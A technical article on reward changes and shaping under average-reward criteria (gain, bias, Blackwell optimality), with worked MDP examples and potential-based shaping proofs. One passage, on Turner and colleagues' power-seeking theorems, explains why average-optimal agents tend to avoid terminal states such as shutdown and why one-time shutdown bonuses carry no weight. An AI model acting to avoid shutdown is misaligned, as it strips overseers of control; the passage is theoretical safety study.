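# Reward changes and shaping under average-reward optimality criteria

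## Gain, bias and Blackwell optimality

Reward shaping adds terms to the reward function of a decision problem while trying to keep the same best behaviour. An addition can preserve the best behaviour under one way of scoring behaviour and change it under another. For a task that ends, the score can be the sum of the rewards. For a task that never ends, that sum is usually infinite, so other scores are used. These include the long-run average reward per step, the extra reward an agent collects before settling into that average, and a discounted sum, in which each step of delay makes a reward count for slightly less.

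A designer may add rewards for intermediate progress to help a learning algorithm succeed sooner, without wanting to change which policy is best. The designer therefore needs to know which reward changes preserve the best policies. An observer who infers a reward from behaviour needs to know this too, because two rewards with the same best policies can produce identical behaviour.

### Models and policies

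A finite Markov decision process (MDP) has finitely many states and actions. When an agent takes action a in state s, it earns an expected reward r(s,a), and the process moves to state s' with probability P(s'|s,a). A policy π is a fixed rule that gives the probability of each action in each state; a deterministic policy never randomises. Under a given policy, the MDP reduces to a Markov chain with rewards, described by the transition matrix P_π and the vector r_π of expected rewards in each state.

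The running example is an MDP called "stay-or-move", with two states, x and y. In either state the agent can stay, for a reward of 1, or move to the other state, for a reward of 0. There are four deterministic policies: stay everywhere, move everywhere, move from x and stay at y, or stay at x and move from y.

A state is recurrent under a policy if a process that starts there is certain to return, and transient otherwise. In stay-or-move, if the agent moves from x and stays at y, then x is transient and y is recurrent. Recurrent states are grouped into recurrent classes, which are sets that the process cannot leave and in which every state can be reached from every other. If the agent stays in both states, there are two recurrent classes, {x} and {y}. If it always moves, the only recurrent class is {x, y}, and the process cycles through it with period two.

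Whether a state is recurrent depends on the policy. The corresponding concept for the model itself is the end component, a set of state-action pairs within which some policy can remain forever while reaching all of the set's states. The pair (x, stay) is an end component on its own, and the two "move" pairs together form another. The pairs (x, move) and (y, stay) do not form one, because an agent limited to them cannot return to x after leaving it.

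An MDP is unichain if every policy has a single recurrent class. It is communicating if, for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second. Stay-or-move is communicating but not unichain, whereas a game in which every line of play leads to one final state is unichain but not communicating. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) point out in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* that discounted-reward theory holds in every class of model, while average-reward theory depends on the class.

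### Gain

Total expected reward cannot rank two policies when both totals are infinite. In stay-or-move, staying everywhere earns 1 + 1 + 1 + …, and moving from x and then staying earns 0 + 1 + 1 + …. Both totals are infinite, although the second policy gives up a unit of reward at the start.

Ronald Howard's answer, in 1960, was to divide by time. The gain g_π(s) is the long-run average reward per step when the process starts in s and follows π. To compute it, let P*_π be the long-run matrix, the limit of the average of the first T powers of P_π:

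P*_π = lim (1/T)(I + P_π + P_π² + … + P_π^(T−1)) as T grows.

Its entry for a pair (s, s') is the long-run fraction of time that the process spends in s' after a start in s. The gain weights each state's reward by that fraction:

g_π = P*_π r_π.

When the agent moves from x and stays at y, both rows of P*_π assign probability 1 to y, where the reward is 1, so the gain is 1 from either start. The averaging in the definition is necessary because the powers of P_π may have no limit. When the agent moves in both states, for example, the powers alternate between two matrices, while their average converges to the matrix whose entries are all 1/2.

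The long-run fraction of time spent in each state does not change if counting starts one step later, so P_π P*_π = P*_π P_π = P*_π. Also, P*_π P*_π = P*_π. It follows that P_π g_π = g_π. The derivations below rely mainly on these identities.

### Bias

The bias h_π(s) is the sum over time of the expected reward minus the gain when the agent starts in s and follows π. If the running sum oscillates, the bias is its long-run average. If the agent moves from x to y and then stays there, it earns 0 on the first step and the gain of 1 on every later step. The bias is therefore −1 at x and 0 at y.

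In a periodic chain, the running sum of reward minus gain can oscillate, and the bias is the long-run average of that sum. Suppose a process alternates between a state with reward 1 and a state with reward 0, so the gain is 1/2. Starting from the first state, the sum goes 1/2, 0, 1/2, 0 and so on, so the bias there is 1/4. The bias of the other state is −1/4.

Two equations determine the bias. Splitting off the first step of the sum gives the Poisson equation,

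g_π + h_π = r_π + P_π h_π.

The second equation is P*_π h_π = 0. Each term of the sum has the form P_π^t (r_π − g_π), and multiplying by P*_π turns it into P*_π r_π − P*_π g_π = g_π − g_π = 0. Adding the two equations yields

(I − P_π + P*_π) h_π = r_π − g_π.

The matrix on the left is invertible. If it maps a vector v to zero, multiplying by P*_π gives P*_π v = 0, so v = P_π v. Then v = P_πᵗ v for every t, and averaging over t gives v = P*_π v = 0. Hence h_π = (I − P_π + P*_π)⁻¹(r_π − g_π). *Advanced Finite Regular Markov Chains* (Nazarathy, 2014) gives these formulas for chains that are irreducible (all states in one recurrent class) and aperiodic, but the argument above needs neither condition.

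Without the condition P*_π h_π = 0, the Poisson equation does not determine h_π uniquely. In a chain with one recurrent class, adding the same constant to every entry of h_π gives another solution, as Ortner (2024) notes in *A Note on the Bias and Kemeny’s Constant in Markov Reward Processes*. Only differences between entries are meaningful in such a chain, and h_π(s) − h_π(s') is the advantage in accumulated reward of starting in s rather than s'.

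The Poisson equation also gives the exact reward over any finite stretch. Replace r_π by g_π + h_π − P_π h_π in the sum of the first T expected rewards. The gains add up to T g_π, and the bias terms cancel in pairs except for the first and the last:

total over T steps = T g_π + h_π − P_π^T h_π.

The total therefore diverges wherever the gain is not zero, at a rate equal to the gain. For the agent that moves from x and then stays, the formula correctly gives a total of T − 1. Dividing by T shows that the average over T steps differs from the gain by at most the span of the bias (its largest entry minus its smallest) divided by T, a bound that *When do discounted-optimal policies also optimize the gain?* (2023) states as a lemma.

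### Discounted value near γ = 1

The other way to handle an infinite total is to multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, once for every step of delay. The discounted value V_γ, which is the sum of γ^t P_π^t r_π over t = 0, 1, 2, …, is always finite. In *Discrete Dynamic Programming*, Blackwell (1962) treated the undiscounted problem as the limit of discounted ones and called this method simpler than Howard's.

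The link between the two runs through the same substitution as before. Writing r_π as g_π + h_π − P_π h_π, the gains sum to g_π/(1−γ), because P_π leaves g_π unchanged. The bias terms no longer cancel exactly, since neighbouring ones carry different powers of γ. They leave

V_γ = g_π/(1−γ) + h_π − (1−γ)(P_π h_π + γ P_π² h_π + γ² P_π³ h_π + …).

The last term is a weighted average of the vectors P_π h_π, P_π² h_π and so on, with weights that add up to one. As γ approaches 1 the weights spread ever more evenly over time, so the weighted average tends to the plain long-run average, P*_π h_π, which is zero. This proves the expansion that Blackwell first gave:

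V_γ = g_π/(1−γ) + h_π + terms that vanish as γ approaches 1.

For stay-or-move, the vanishing terms are zero under every deterministic policy, so one can read the gain and the bias directly from the discounted value.

| Policy | Gain from x, y | Bias at x, y | Discounted value from x, y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay everywhere | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1/(1−γ), 1/(1−γ) |
| Move from x, stay at y | 1, 1 | −1, 0 | γ/(1−γ), 1/(1−γ) |
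| Stay at x, move from y | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | 1/(1−γ), γ/(1−γ) |
| Move everywhere | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

### The order of the criteria

Suppose two policies start from the same state. If their gains differ, the difference in g_π/(1−γ) grows without limit as γ approaches 1 and outweighs the other terms, so the policy with the higher gain has the higher discounted value when γ is close enough to 1. If the gains are equal, these terms cancel, and the policy with the higher bias has the higher discounted value for such γ. A policy is gain-optimal if it has the highest gain from every state, and bias-optimal if it has the highest bias among gain-optimal policies. The restriction to gain-optimal policies is essential. In stay-or-move, for example, the policy that moves everywhere earns nothing, but its bias of 0 is as high as that of any policy in the table.

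Three of the four deterministic policies in the table are gain-optimal. Only the policy that stays everywhere is bias-optimal, because each of the other two has bias −1 in one state. Randomising does not avoid this loss, because a policy that stays at y and moves from x with positive probability at each step eventually moves once and loses one unit.

Arthur Veinott turned this comparison into a family of criteria in 1969. A policy π is n-discount optimal, for n = −1, 0, 1, …, if for every state and every rival policy π′ the difference in discounted value, V_γ^π − V_γ^π′, divided by (1−γ)^n, has a limit of at least zero as γ approaches 1. For n = −1, this means multiplying the difference by 1−γ, which leaves only the difference in gains in the limit, so the criterion is gain optimality. For n = 0, it is bias optimality. Larger n magnifies differences that shrink as γ approaches 1, and each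 criterion implies all those with smaller n.

The remainder in the expansion shows what the higher orders measure. It equals (1−γ)/γ times the sum of h_π and the discounted value of a second problem with the same transitions and the reward −h_π. When two policies have the same gain and the same bias in every state, the comparison therefore next depends on the bias of this second problem. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (Boone and Tuynman, 2025) defines the bias of each higher order in this way, as the bias for a reward equal to minus the bias of the previous order.

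Dewanto and Gallagher give a three-state example in which two routes to a final state both bring a total reward of 2, so their gain and bias are equal and only the order n = 1 distinguishes them. For instance, suppose one route gives a reward of 2 immediately and the other gives 1 immediately and 1 a step later. Both have bias 2 at the start. The second route also passes through a state with bias 1, so the n = 1 term is −2 for the first route and −(2 + 1) = −3 for the second. The first route is therefore better, which agrees with discounting, since 2 exceeds 1 + γ for any γ < 1.

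Blackwell optimality is the last criterion in the sequence. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor above some threshold smaller than one. Such a policy always exists in a finite MDP. For each γ some deterministic policy is optimal, and there are only finitely many deterministic policies, so one of them must be optimal for a sequence of discount factors that tends to 1. The value V_γ of a policy π solves the linear system (I − γP_π)V_γ = r_π, so each of its entries is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two such ratios can change sign only finitely often. So once γ is close enough to 1, the ranking of deterministic policies at each state no longer changes, and the policy that was optimal along the sequence is optimal for all such γ. In stay-or-move, staying everywhere earns 1 per step, the most any policy can collect, so it is optimal for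 every γ. A policy that ever moves falls short of 1/(1−γ) from some state, so staying everywhere is the only Blackwell-optimal policy.

Veinott showed that a policy is Blackwell-optimal exactly when it is n-discount optimal for every n, and that checking n up to the number of states is enough. Later work lowered this bound by the number of recurrent classes under the Blackwell-optimal policy. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) lowers it further for models with rational transition probabilities and integer rewards no larger than W in absolute value. With N states, it is enough to check n up to a bound that grows like √(N(1 + log W)). The paper's results cover two-player games in which one player moves at a time, which include MDPs as the one-player case.

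Bias can also be interpreted without discounting. By the formula for T steps, the total rewards of two policies with equal gain differ by the difference in their biases, plus terms that average to zero over time. Ranking policies by averaged finite-horizon totals therefore gives the same order as letting γ approach 1. In *Conditions for the Equivalence of Optimality Criteria in Dynamic Programming*, Flynn credits Denardo, Miller and Lippman with the proof for finite models and shows that the two orders can differ when there are infinitely many states.

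### Why gain alone leaves ties

Lewis and Puterman, in *Bias Optimality*, call the gain "underselective". They describe a warehouse manager who has found a reordering rule that minimizes long-run average cost. The manager could follow any other rule for a month, or for ten years, before switching to the optimal one, and the long-run average would be the same, because a one-time payment or loss does not change an average over infinitely many steps.

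The smallest example has two states. In state 1 the agent chooses between a reward of 100 and a reward of 1, and either choice leads to state 2, which gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. The gain is 1 in both cases. The bias at state 1 is 99 for the first action and 0 for the second, so bias optimality selects the reward of 100.

A task that ends is usually fitted into this framework by adding a final state that gives zero reward forever. Dewanto and Gallagher observe that every policy that reaches this state has gain zero, so all these policies tie on gain. Their bias is the expected total reward before the end, which is the task's original objective.

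In both examples the difference lies in transient states, but policies with equal gain can also differ when no state is transient. Dewanto and Gallagher state that a gain-optimal policy is also Blackwell-optimal in models where every policy keeps all states in one recurrent class, which a small example contradicts. From state w the process always moves to state u, with reward 1. At u the agent can move to w for certain, with reward −1, or make an attempt, with reward −1/2, that succeeds half the time and otherwise leaves it at u. Both states are recurrent under every policy. The expected total reward over a round trip is zero, so every policy has gain zero. Solving the two equations for the bias gives −1/2 at u and 1/2 at w for the certain move, and −1/3 and 2/3 for the attempt. The discounted values from u are −1/(1+γ) and −1/(2+γ), so the attempt is better for every γ, although both choices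 have the same gain.

Finding a bias-optimal policy takes more work than finding a gain-optimal one, but the same kinds of methods apply. *Computing a Bias-Optimal Policy in a Discrete-Time Markov Decision Problem* breaks the task into a sequence of three ordinary decision problems, each solvable by linear programming or policy iteration (repeated evaluation and improvement of a policy). This method requires a known model. The survey *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning* found several learning algorithms that provably reach gain-optimal policies, but none that could reliably pick out the bias-optimal ones among those policies.

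### The average optimality equation

In a unichain or communicating MDP the highest gain is the same number g from every state. For the communicating case the reason is that an agent can always travel first to wherever the gain is highest, and the journey does not affect the average. The average optimality equation then reads

g + h(s) = max over a of [r(s,a) + Σ P(s'|s,a) h(s')],

where the sum runs over all next states s'. The unknowns are the number g and the function h. Where the highest gain varies with the starting state, a second condition comes first: g(s) must be the largest expected gain of the next state, and the maximum above runs only over the actions that attain it.

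The bias h of a Blackwell-optimal policy always solves the average-reward optimality equation. For γ near 1, the policy's value satisfies V_γ(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V_γ(s') for every action, with equality for the actions it takes. Substituting the expansion of V_γ, using γ/(1−γ) = 1/(1−γ) − 1, and letting γ approach 1 gives g + h(s) ≥ r(s,a) + Σ P(s'|s,a) h(s'), again with equality for the actions the policy takes.

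Any solution (g, h) of the optimality equation identifies the gain-optimal policies. For a policy π, define the slack in state s as the nonnegative amount by which its action falls short of the maximum, g + h(s) − r_π(s) − (P_π h)(s). Multiplying the slack by P*_π cancels the terms in h and leaves g − g_π. A policy's gain therefore falls below the optimum by exactly the long-run average of its slack. It follows that a policy is gain-optimal if and only if its slack is zero in every state that is recurrent under it, though its slack may be positive in transient states.

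For stay-or-move, g = 1, and the equation at x becomes 1 + h(x) = max(1 + h(x), h(y)). It holds whenever h(y) is at most h(x) + 1. The equation at y is the same with x and y swapped, so every h whose two values differ by at most 1 is a solution. Schweitzer and Federgruen prove in *The Functional Equations of Undiscounted Markov Renewal Programming* that solutions are in general unique only up to a certain number of constants, which can be varied independently within limits. Here there are two constants, one for x and one for y, and the limit is that they differ by at most 1.

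With h = 0, the action "move" has slack 1 in both states. The policy that moves from x and then stays at y incurs that slack only at x, which is transient, so it remains gain-optimal. The policy that moves in both states incurs the slack at every step, and its gain drops to 0. The first policy's bias, −1 at x and 0 at y, also solves the average optimality equation. A policy can therefore satisfy this equation with its own gain and bias without being bias-optimal.

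Boone and Tuynman call a policy Bellman-optimal if it passes this test and satisfies the condition on gains. They consider algorithms that sample an unknown communicating MDP and try to stop with an optimal policy at a chosen level of confidence. Stopping in finite time is possible if and only if exactly one policy is Bellman-optimal, whether the aim is gain, bias or Blackwell optimality. Stay-or-move has three Bellman-optimal policies, so these algorithms can't stop in finite time there. If the reward for staying at x were even slightly below 1, the only deterministic gain-optimal policy would be to move from x and stay at y, and no finite sample can rule out an arbitrarily small shortfall.

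## Rewards that the long-run average does not register

In stay-or-move, an agent that moves once and then stays gives up one unit of reward, yet its gain equals that of an agent that stays from the start. A much larger loss would not change the gain either. Suppose the reward for moving from x to y is −1,000,000 instead of 0, with all other rewards unchanged. An agent that starts in x, moves and then stays at y has collected −1,000,000 + (T − 1) after T steps. Its average reward is therefore 1 − 1,000,001/T, which tends to 1 as T grows.

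| Steps taken | Average reward so far |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | −999.001 |
| 1,000,000 | −0.000001 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.998999999 |

The gain is still 1, although the average takes about a hundred million steps to come within 0.01 of it. The three deterministic policies that were gain-optimal remain so. Only the gain of the policy that moves in both states changes, falling from 0 to −500,000.

### Why transient rewards have zero weight

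For individual actions, the formula g_π = P*_π r_π becomes

g_π(s) = Σ P*_π(s,s') π(a|s') r(s',a),

where the sum runs over all states s' and actions a, and π(a|s') is the probability that π takes a in s'. The weight on r(s',a) is therefore the long-run fraction of steps on which the agent takes a in s'. If s' is transient, the process returns to it with a probability f smaller than 1. Once the process has reached s', the expected number of visits is 1 + f + f² + … = 1/(1−f). Dividing this finite number by an ever larger T gives zero in the limit.

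*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019) defines a transient state as one with zero weight in the long-run average. These zero weights also limit some learning methods. *Approximate discounting-free policy evaluation from transient and recurrent states* (2022) lists a least-squares method for estimating average-reward values as inapplicable to a chain whose only recurrent state has zero reward, because every other state has a long-run probability of zero.

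*Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) points out that total rewards can be finite only if the reward in every recurrent state is zero. A finite total therefore consists entirely of rewards from transient states, which do not affect the gain.

### When a reward can change freely

A reward with zero weight under one policy can still affect the choice of policy, but only if some other policy could collect it again and again.

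Suppose first that the agent cannot move back from y. The pair (x, move) then belongs to no end component, and its reward can take any value without affecting the gain of any policy. To prove this for a general pair (s,a) in no end component, let f* be the highest probability, over all ways of continuing, of ever returning to s after taking a there. Some deterministic policy attains this maximum. If f* were 1, an agent that took a in s and otherwise followed that policy would return to s with certainty every time. The recurrent class containing s, together with the actions the agent takes there, would then be an end component containing (s,a), which is a contradiction. So f* is below 1, and the expected number of times the agent takes the pair is at most 1/(1−f*) under any policy.

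The bound can be large. If an attempt to move from x succeeds one time in ten, an agent that keeps trying makes ten attempts on average. With a reward of −1,000,000 per attempt, it loses ten million on average, but its gain is still 1. An observer who knows only that the agent maximises gain can therefore infer nothing about the reward for an attempt. Changing the rewards on such state-action pairs is one way to preserve every gain, and adding potential differences is another.

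The test applies to state-action pairs rather than states. In this one-way model, x belongs to an end component because the agent can stay there forever, but looking only at exploratory policies can hide this. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* proves that all policies that give every action positive probability have the same transient states. In the one-way model, every such policy eventually leaves x, so x is transient under all of them. Yet raising the reward for staying at x from 1 to 3 makes staying there forever the only gain-optimal behaviour from x.

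If the agent can again move from y to x, the pair (x, move) is still transient for an agent that moves once and then stays at y, but it is recurrent for an agent that always moves. If moving from x gives reward m, the agent that always moves averages m/2 per step, which exceeds 1 when m exceeds 2. A large enough bonus for a step that the best policies take at most once therefore makes the agent cycle between x and y to collect it repeatedly.

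If no gain-optimal policy takes such a pair in the long run, lowering its reward is harmless because this reduces the gain only of policies that were already inferior. Raising the reward is harmless until an inferior policy ties for the best. An inferior policy that takes the pair in the long run ties when the increase equals its shortfall in gain divided by the fraction of steps it spends on the pair, both measured from the same start. The limit is the smallest such increase over all these policies. For (x, move), the policy that always moves falls short by 1 and spends half its steps on the pair, so the limit is 2.

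There is no such margin if the pair is recurrent under one of several gain-optimal policies. For example, an agent that moves to y and stays there never chooses to stay at x, but its policy is no longer gain-optimal if the reward for staying at x rises even slightly above 1.

A choice in a transient state can also matter when its reward does not. Let staying at y pay 2, and let moving from x still pay −1,000,000. An agent that stays at x has gain 1, and one that moves and then stays at y has gain 2, so moving is the only gain-optimal choice. The choice determines which recurrent class the process enters, and therefore which later rewards have positive weight. In the average optimality equation, g is 2 and the condition at x is

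2 + h(x) = max(1 + h(x), −1,000,000 + h(y)).

This requires h(y) − h(x) = 1,000,002. If the reward for moving changes, h(y) − h(x) changes by the same amount in the opposite direction, and staying at x keeps its slack of 1. This holds until the reward for moving exceeds 4, when moving forever becomes better.

| Model | (x, move) in an end component? | Gain-optimal behaviour from x when moving from x pays m |
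|---|---|---|
| Stay-or-move | Yes | m < 2: stay, or move and then stay; m > 2: always move |
| Without the move from y | No | Stay or move, for every m |
| Staying at y pays 2 | Yes | m < 4: move, then stay at y; m > 4: always move |
| Staying at y pays 2, without the move from y | No | Move, for every m |

Learning algorithms must therefore account for transient states even when they maximise only the gain. *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (2026), which treats models with several recurrent classes, bases its formula for improving a policy on a measure of visits to recurrent states and a measure of visits to transient states.

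### Turner's average-optimal policies

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) use the zero weight to study which behaviour is optimal for most reward functions in a given environment. Their rewards depend only on the state. They define a recurrent state distribution as the limit, as γ approaches 1, of 1−γ times the discounted number of visits to each state. Applying the expansion of V_γ to a reward of 1 in a single state shows that this distribution is a row of P*_π. They call a policy average-optimal if its distribution from every state gives the highest expected reward. This is gain optimality for deterministic policies.

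In the worked example, an agent that begins in the starting state can settle into any of six long-run state distributions. None of them gives any weight to the starting state or to the two states the agent passes through on its way to the left and right cycles, so the rewards of these three states do not affect which policies are average-optimal.

Turner and colleagues prove that average-optimal policies tend to end up in larger sets of recurrent state distributions. "Tend" means that, across all rearrangements of the rewards among the states, the larger set is favoured at least as often as the smaller one. Since a terminal state offers only one distribution, most rewards make it average-optimal to avoid that state if the agent can reach several others where it could stay. Researchers often model shutdown as a terminal state, so the result applies to it too. A one-time bonus for entering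 the terminal state would not change this, however large, because no end component contains the step into a state that the agent can never leave. The terminal state's own reward does affect the average, since the agent collects it forever.

The theorem concerns only where the agent ends up. As Turner and colleagues note, a robot that avoids settling in the middle of a room may still pass through it.

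The paper's statement that optimal policies ignore transient reward when γ = 1 holds for average-optimal policies. But the paper also defines an optimal set at γ = 1 as the limit of the sets of discounted-optimal policies. In a finite MDP, that limit is the set of deterministic Blackwell-optimal policies. These policies are also average-optimal (*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, 2023), but they take transient rewards into account.

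### A preference that no average reward can express

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare ways of specifying an objective by which rankings of policies each can produce when the designer is free to choose the rewards. They use an example with two routes to the same recurrent class.

Their example has four states. From the start state, one action leads to state A and another to state B. Both A and B lead to C, where the process stays forever. The only two deterministic policies differ in their first action. Both earn the reward for staying in C at every step from the third onwards, so that reward is the long-run average of both policies. No choice of rewards can make one policy's average higher than the other's. With discounting, a reward of 1 for the step to A and 0 for everything else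 gives the policies values of 1 and 0, so the policy that goes through A ranks first.

Average reward can rank policies in ways that discounted reward cannot. In a second example, the agent can stay in the starting state or leave it forever, and a policy leaves with probability α at each step. If each step spent in the starting state gives a reward of 1, the gain is 1 for α = 0 and 0 for every positive α. With α = 0.001, the agent stays for a thousand steps on average, and its average reward over the first thousand steps is about 0.63, but its gain is still 0. No discounted reward ranks α = 0 first and all other policies equal, because discounted value varies continuously with α.

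In the four-state example, no average reward can make the route through A the only optimal one. In the second example, discounted reward can make α = 0 the only optimal policy, with the same reward of 1 per step, although it does not reproduce the ties among inferior policies. Subramani and colleagues compare complete rankings because training may not reach an optimal policy, in which case the order of the others matters.

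The four-state result depends on C being the same state whichever route the agent took. If the model records the route, C splits into two states, and a reward of 1 in one and 0 in the other gives the two policies gains of 1 and 0. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) uses such memory to turn conditions on infinite runs into average rewards. Examples of these conditions are reaching one state eventually and visiting another infinitely often. The paper pairs each state of the MDP with a record of the run's progress towards the condition. A run then averages 1 only if it enters a suitable end component of the enlarged model and never leaves.

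### Start-up costs and irreversible losses

The zero weight is an advantage for conditions of this sort. An agent that must keep returning to a charging station forever may take any route to its final circuit, and the time it spends on the way should not lower its score. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* proves that no policy's expected average exceeds its probability of meeting the condition, and that whatever probability a policy achieves, some policy has an expected average at least that high. The best achievable average therefore equals the best achievable probability.

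Gain is also a reasonable criterion when initial losses are small compared with the total reward the agent will collect over its working life. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) justifies this by noting that if one policy has a higher average reward than another, its total reward is also higher from some step onwards. How soon this happens depends on the initial loss and the difference in gain. If moving from x gives a reward of −1,000,000 and staying at y gives 2 per step, the agent that moves is ahead of the agent that stays at x after 1,000,002 steps, or less than twelve days at one step per second. If staying at y gives 1.000001 per step, this takes about a trillion steps, or more than 30,000 years. Moving is gain-optimal in both cases.

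The second case shows why gain is unsuitable when a single irreversible loss matters. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) gives the example of a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because its reward function was wrong. Correcting the reward afterwards does not undo the damage. Turner uses the example to discuss misspecified rewards in general, but in an average-reward model, the effect of the loss also depends heavily on how the designer represents it. If the robot receives a one-time penalty for the breakage, that penalty has zero weight whenever the breakage belongs to no end component. If the breakage instead reduces output by 0.001 at every later step, the gain falls by 0.001, and a gain-optimal robot would accept any one-time penalty to prevent it.

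A designer can make an irreversible loss lower the average by representing its lasting effects in the recurrent states. However, even the smallest permanent reduction in reward outweighs every one-time loss, and a loss without permanent effects does not affect the average at all. Neither treatment suits a loss that is serious but finite, such as an injury to a worker in a factory whose output soon recovers.

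### Bias as a tie-break

The bias gives transient rewards a finite weight. Adding δ to the reward of a pair that is transient under π leaves the gain of π unchanged, so the sum of reward minus gain increases by δ each time the agent takes the pair. The bias at a starting state therefore changes by δ times the expected number of times the agent takes the pair from that start. The attempt that succeeds one time in ten is made ten times on average, so adding −1,000,000 to its reward lowers the bias at x by ten million.

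In stay-or-move with the million-unit loss, the policy that stays everywhere is bias-optimal. Its bias at x is 0, compared with −1,000,001 for moving and then staying. A bonus too small to affect the gain-optimal set can also change which policy is bias-optimal. If moving from x gives a reward of 1.5, the same policies are gain-optimal as before, but the policy that moves from x and then stays at y now has a bias of 0.5 at x and becomes bias-optimal.

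*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* proves that when two policies have the same average reward, the one with the higher bias has the higher total reward from some step onwards. In periodic chains, this may hold only for averaged totals.

The bias has this effect only among policies with the highest gain. When staying at y pays 2, the policy of moving has a bias of −1,000,002 at x, and the policy of staying has a bias of 0 there. Bias optimality still requires the move, because staying at x is not gain-optimal. The same is true if staying at y pays only 1.000001, or if the loss is a trillion instead of a million. Discounted reward with a fixed γ trades off the loss against the higher reward at y. With the original loss of a million and a reward of 2 at y, moving is better only if γ exceeds 1,000,001/1,000,002, or about 0.999999.

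## Potential differences without discounting

In stay-or-move, a reward above 2 for moving from x makes the agent cycle between the two states to collect it repeatedly. Undiscounted shaping removes this incentive by taking the bonus back when the agent returns. The designer chooses a potential Φ, which assigns a number to each state, and adds Φ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward of each transition from s to s'. With Φ(x) = 0 and Φ(y) = 1,000,000, the agent receives an extra million each time it moves from x to y and loses a million each time it moves back. These changes cancel and staying adds nothing, so every policy has the same gain as before.

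### Two proofs that gains do not change

Let the agent pass through states s_0, s_1, …, s_N. The rewards added over these N steps are

[Φ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + [Φ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + … + [Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_(N−1))] = Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0).

Every intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so the sum telescopes. In a finite MDP, the total cannot exceed the largest potential minus the smallest, so the average over N steps tends to zero as N grows. In the example with a potential of a million, shaping changes the average over a billion steps by at most 0.001.

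The potential terms cancel along each path, so the result holds even if the agent uses memory, randomises or changes its rule over time. *A Potential Reduction Algorithm for Two-person Zero-sum Mean Payoff Stochastic Games* (Boros, Elbassioni and colleagues, 2015) gives this proof for two-player games, which include MDPs as the one-player case.

For a fixed policy π, matrices give the same result. The expected addition in each state is the corresponding entry of P_πΦ − Φ, so the gain after shaping is

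P*_π [r_π + (P_π − I)Φ] = g_π + (P*_π P_π − P*_π)Φ = g_π.

The last step uses the identity P*_π P_π = P*_π. In the long run the process enters each state as often as it leaves it, so the reward change adds Φ(s) as often as it subtracts it. *On Canonical Forms for Two-person Zero-sum Limit Average Payoff Stochastic Games* (Boros, Elbassioni and colleagues, 2011) presents both arguments. It adds the potential of the current state and subtracts that of the next one, so its potentials have the opposite sign to Φ.

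The added potential differences sum to zero on any path that returns to its starting state. Discounted shaping lacks this property. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that every transition around a cycle may carry a positive shaping reward, although the agent still cannot raise its discounted return by looping.

### Unbounded potentials

The proofs can fail when there are infinitely many states. Suppose the states are 0, 1, 2, …, and at each step the agent either stays, for a reward of 1/2, or advances to the next number, for a reward of 0. Staying forever has gain 1/2 and advancing forever has gain 0. With Φ(n) = n, each advance earns an extra 1, so advancing forever has gain 1 and becomes the better policy. The sum of the extra rewards still telescopes to Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0), but this difference is N when the agent always advances, so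 its average over N steps stays at 1.

Shaping preserves a policy's gain from a given start state whenever E[Φ(s_N)]/N tends to zero as N grows. This holds for every bounded potential and for some unbounded ones. For example, if Φ(n) = √n, an agent that starts at 0 and advances one state per step collects a total shaping reward of √N in N steps, so its average per step is 1/√N, which tends to zero.

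Whether an unbounded potential is harmless also depends on the process. In a random walk on the integers that goes up or down by 1 with equal probability, the expected distance from the start after N steps grows like √N, so Φ(n) = |n| leaves the gain unchanged. With Φ(n) = n², however, the expected added reward from state n is [(n+1)² + (n−1)²]/2 − n² = 1 at every step, so the gain rises by 1. The matrix proof does not apply to this walk because the long-run fraction of time in each state is zero. This makes P*_π the zero matrix, so P*_π r_π no longer gives the gain.

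### Scaling, constants and redistribution

Multiplying every reward by a positive number λ multiplies every gain by λ, and adding a constant c to every reward adds c to every gain. Both changes keep the order of the policies. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes scaling as a change of units and the constant as "background" reward that the agent gets whatever it does.

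Adding a constant c to the reward shifts every policy's average reward, or gain, by c, so the ranking of policies stays the same. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) notes that a constant shift makes the total undiscounted reward diverge. In a finite MDP, a nonzero constant is never a potential difference, because it changes every gain and a potential difference changes none. Scaling the reward by λ, then adding c and a potential difference, turns each gain g_π into λg_π + c.

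Rewards can also depend on the next state. The gain then depends on them only through their expectation,

r(s,a) = Σ P(s'|s,a) r(s,a,s').

If an action leads to x or y with equal probability and gives a reward of 10 in either case, the designer could instead give 110 on reaching x and −90 on reaching y. The expected reward remains 10, so every gain stays the same. This redistribution relies on exact knowledge of the transition probabilities. If the chance of reaching x were 0.6, the expected reward would rise to 30. Adding potential differences to the rewards preserves gains whatever the transition probabilities are.

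### From graphs to stochastic games

Potential differences are older than reinforcement learning. In *Maximum-Minimum Sätze über Graphen* (1958), Gallai proved that if a finite directed graph has numerical edge values and no directed cycle with a positive total, then each vertex can be assigned a number s so that s(end) − s(start) is at least the value of each edge. For s he took the largest total along any path that ends at the vertex. Subtracting s(end) − s(start) from each edge's value keeps the total around every cycle the same and leaves no edge with a positive value.

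Gallai used this device to prove a family of theorems that includes the max-flow min-cut theorem, which equates the largest flow through a network with the smallest capacity of a cut. Tests based on cycle totals are older. Schrijver describes a 1930 article in which A. N. Tolstoi developed a negative-cycle criterion for transport problems and applied it to the Soviet railway network.

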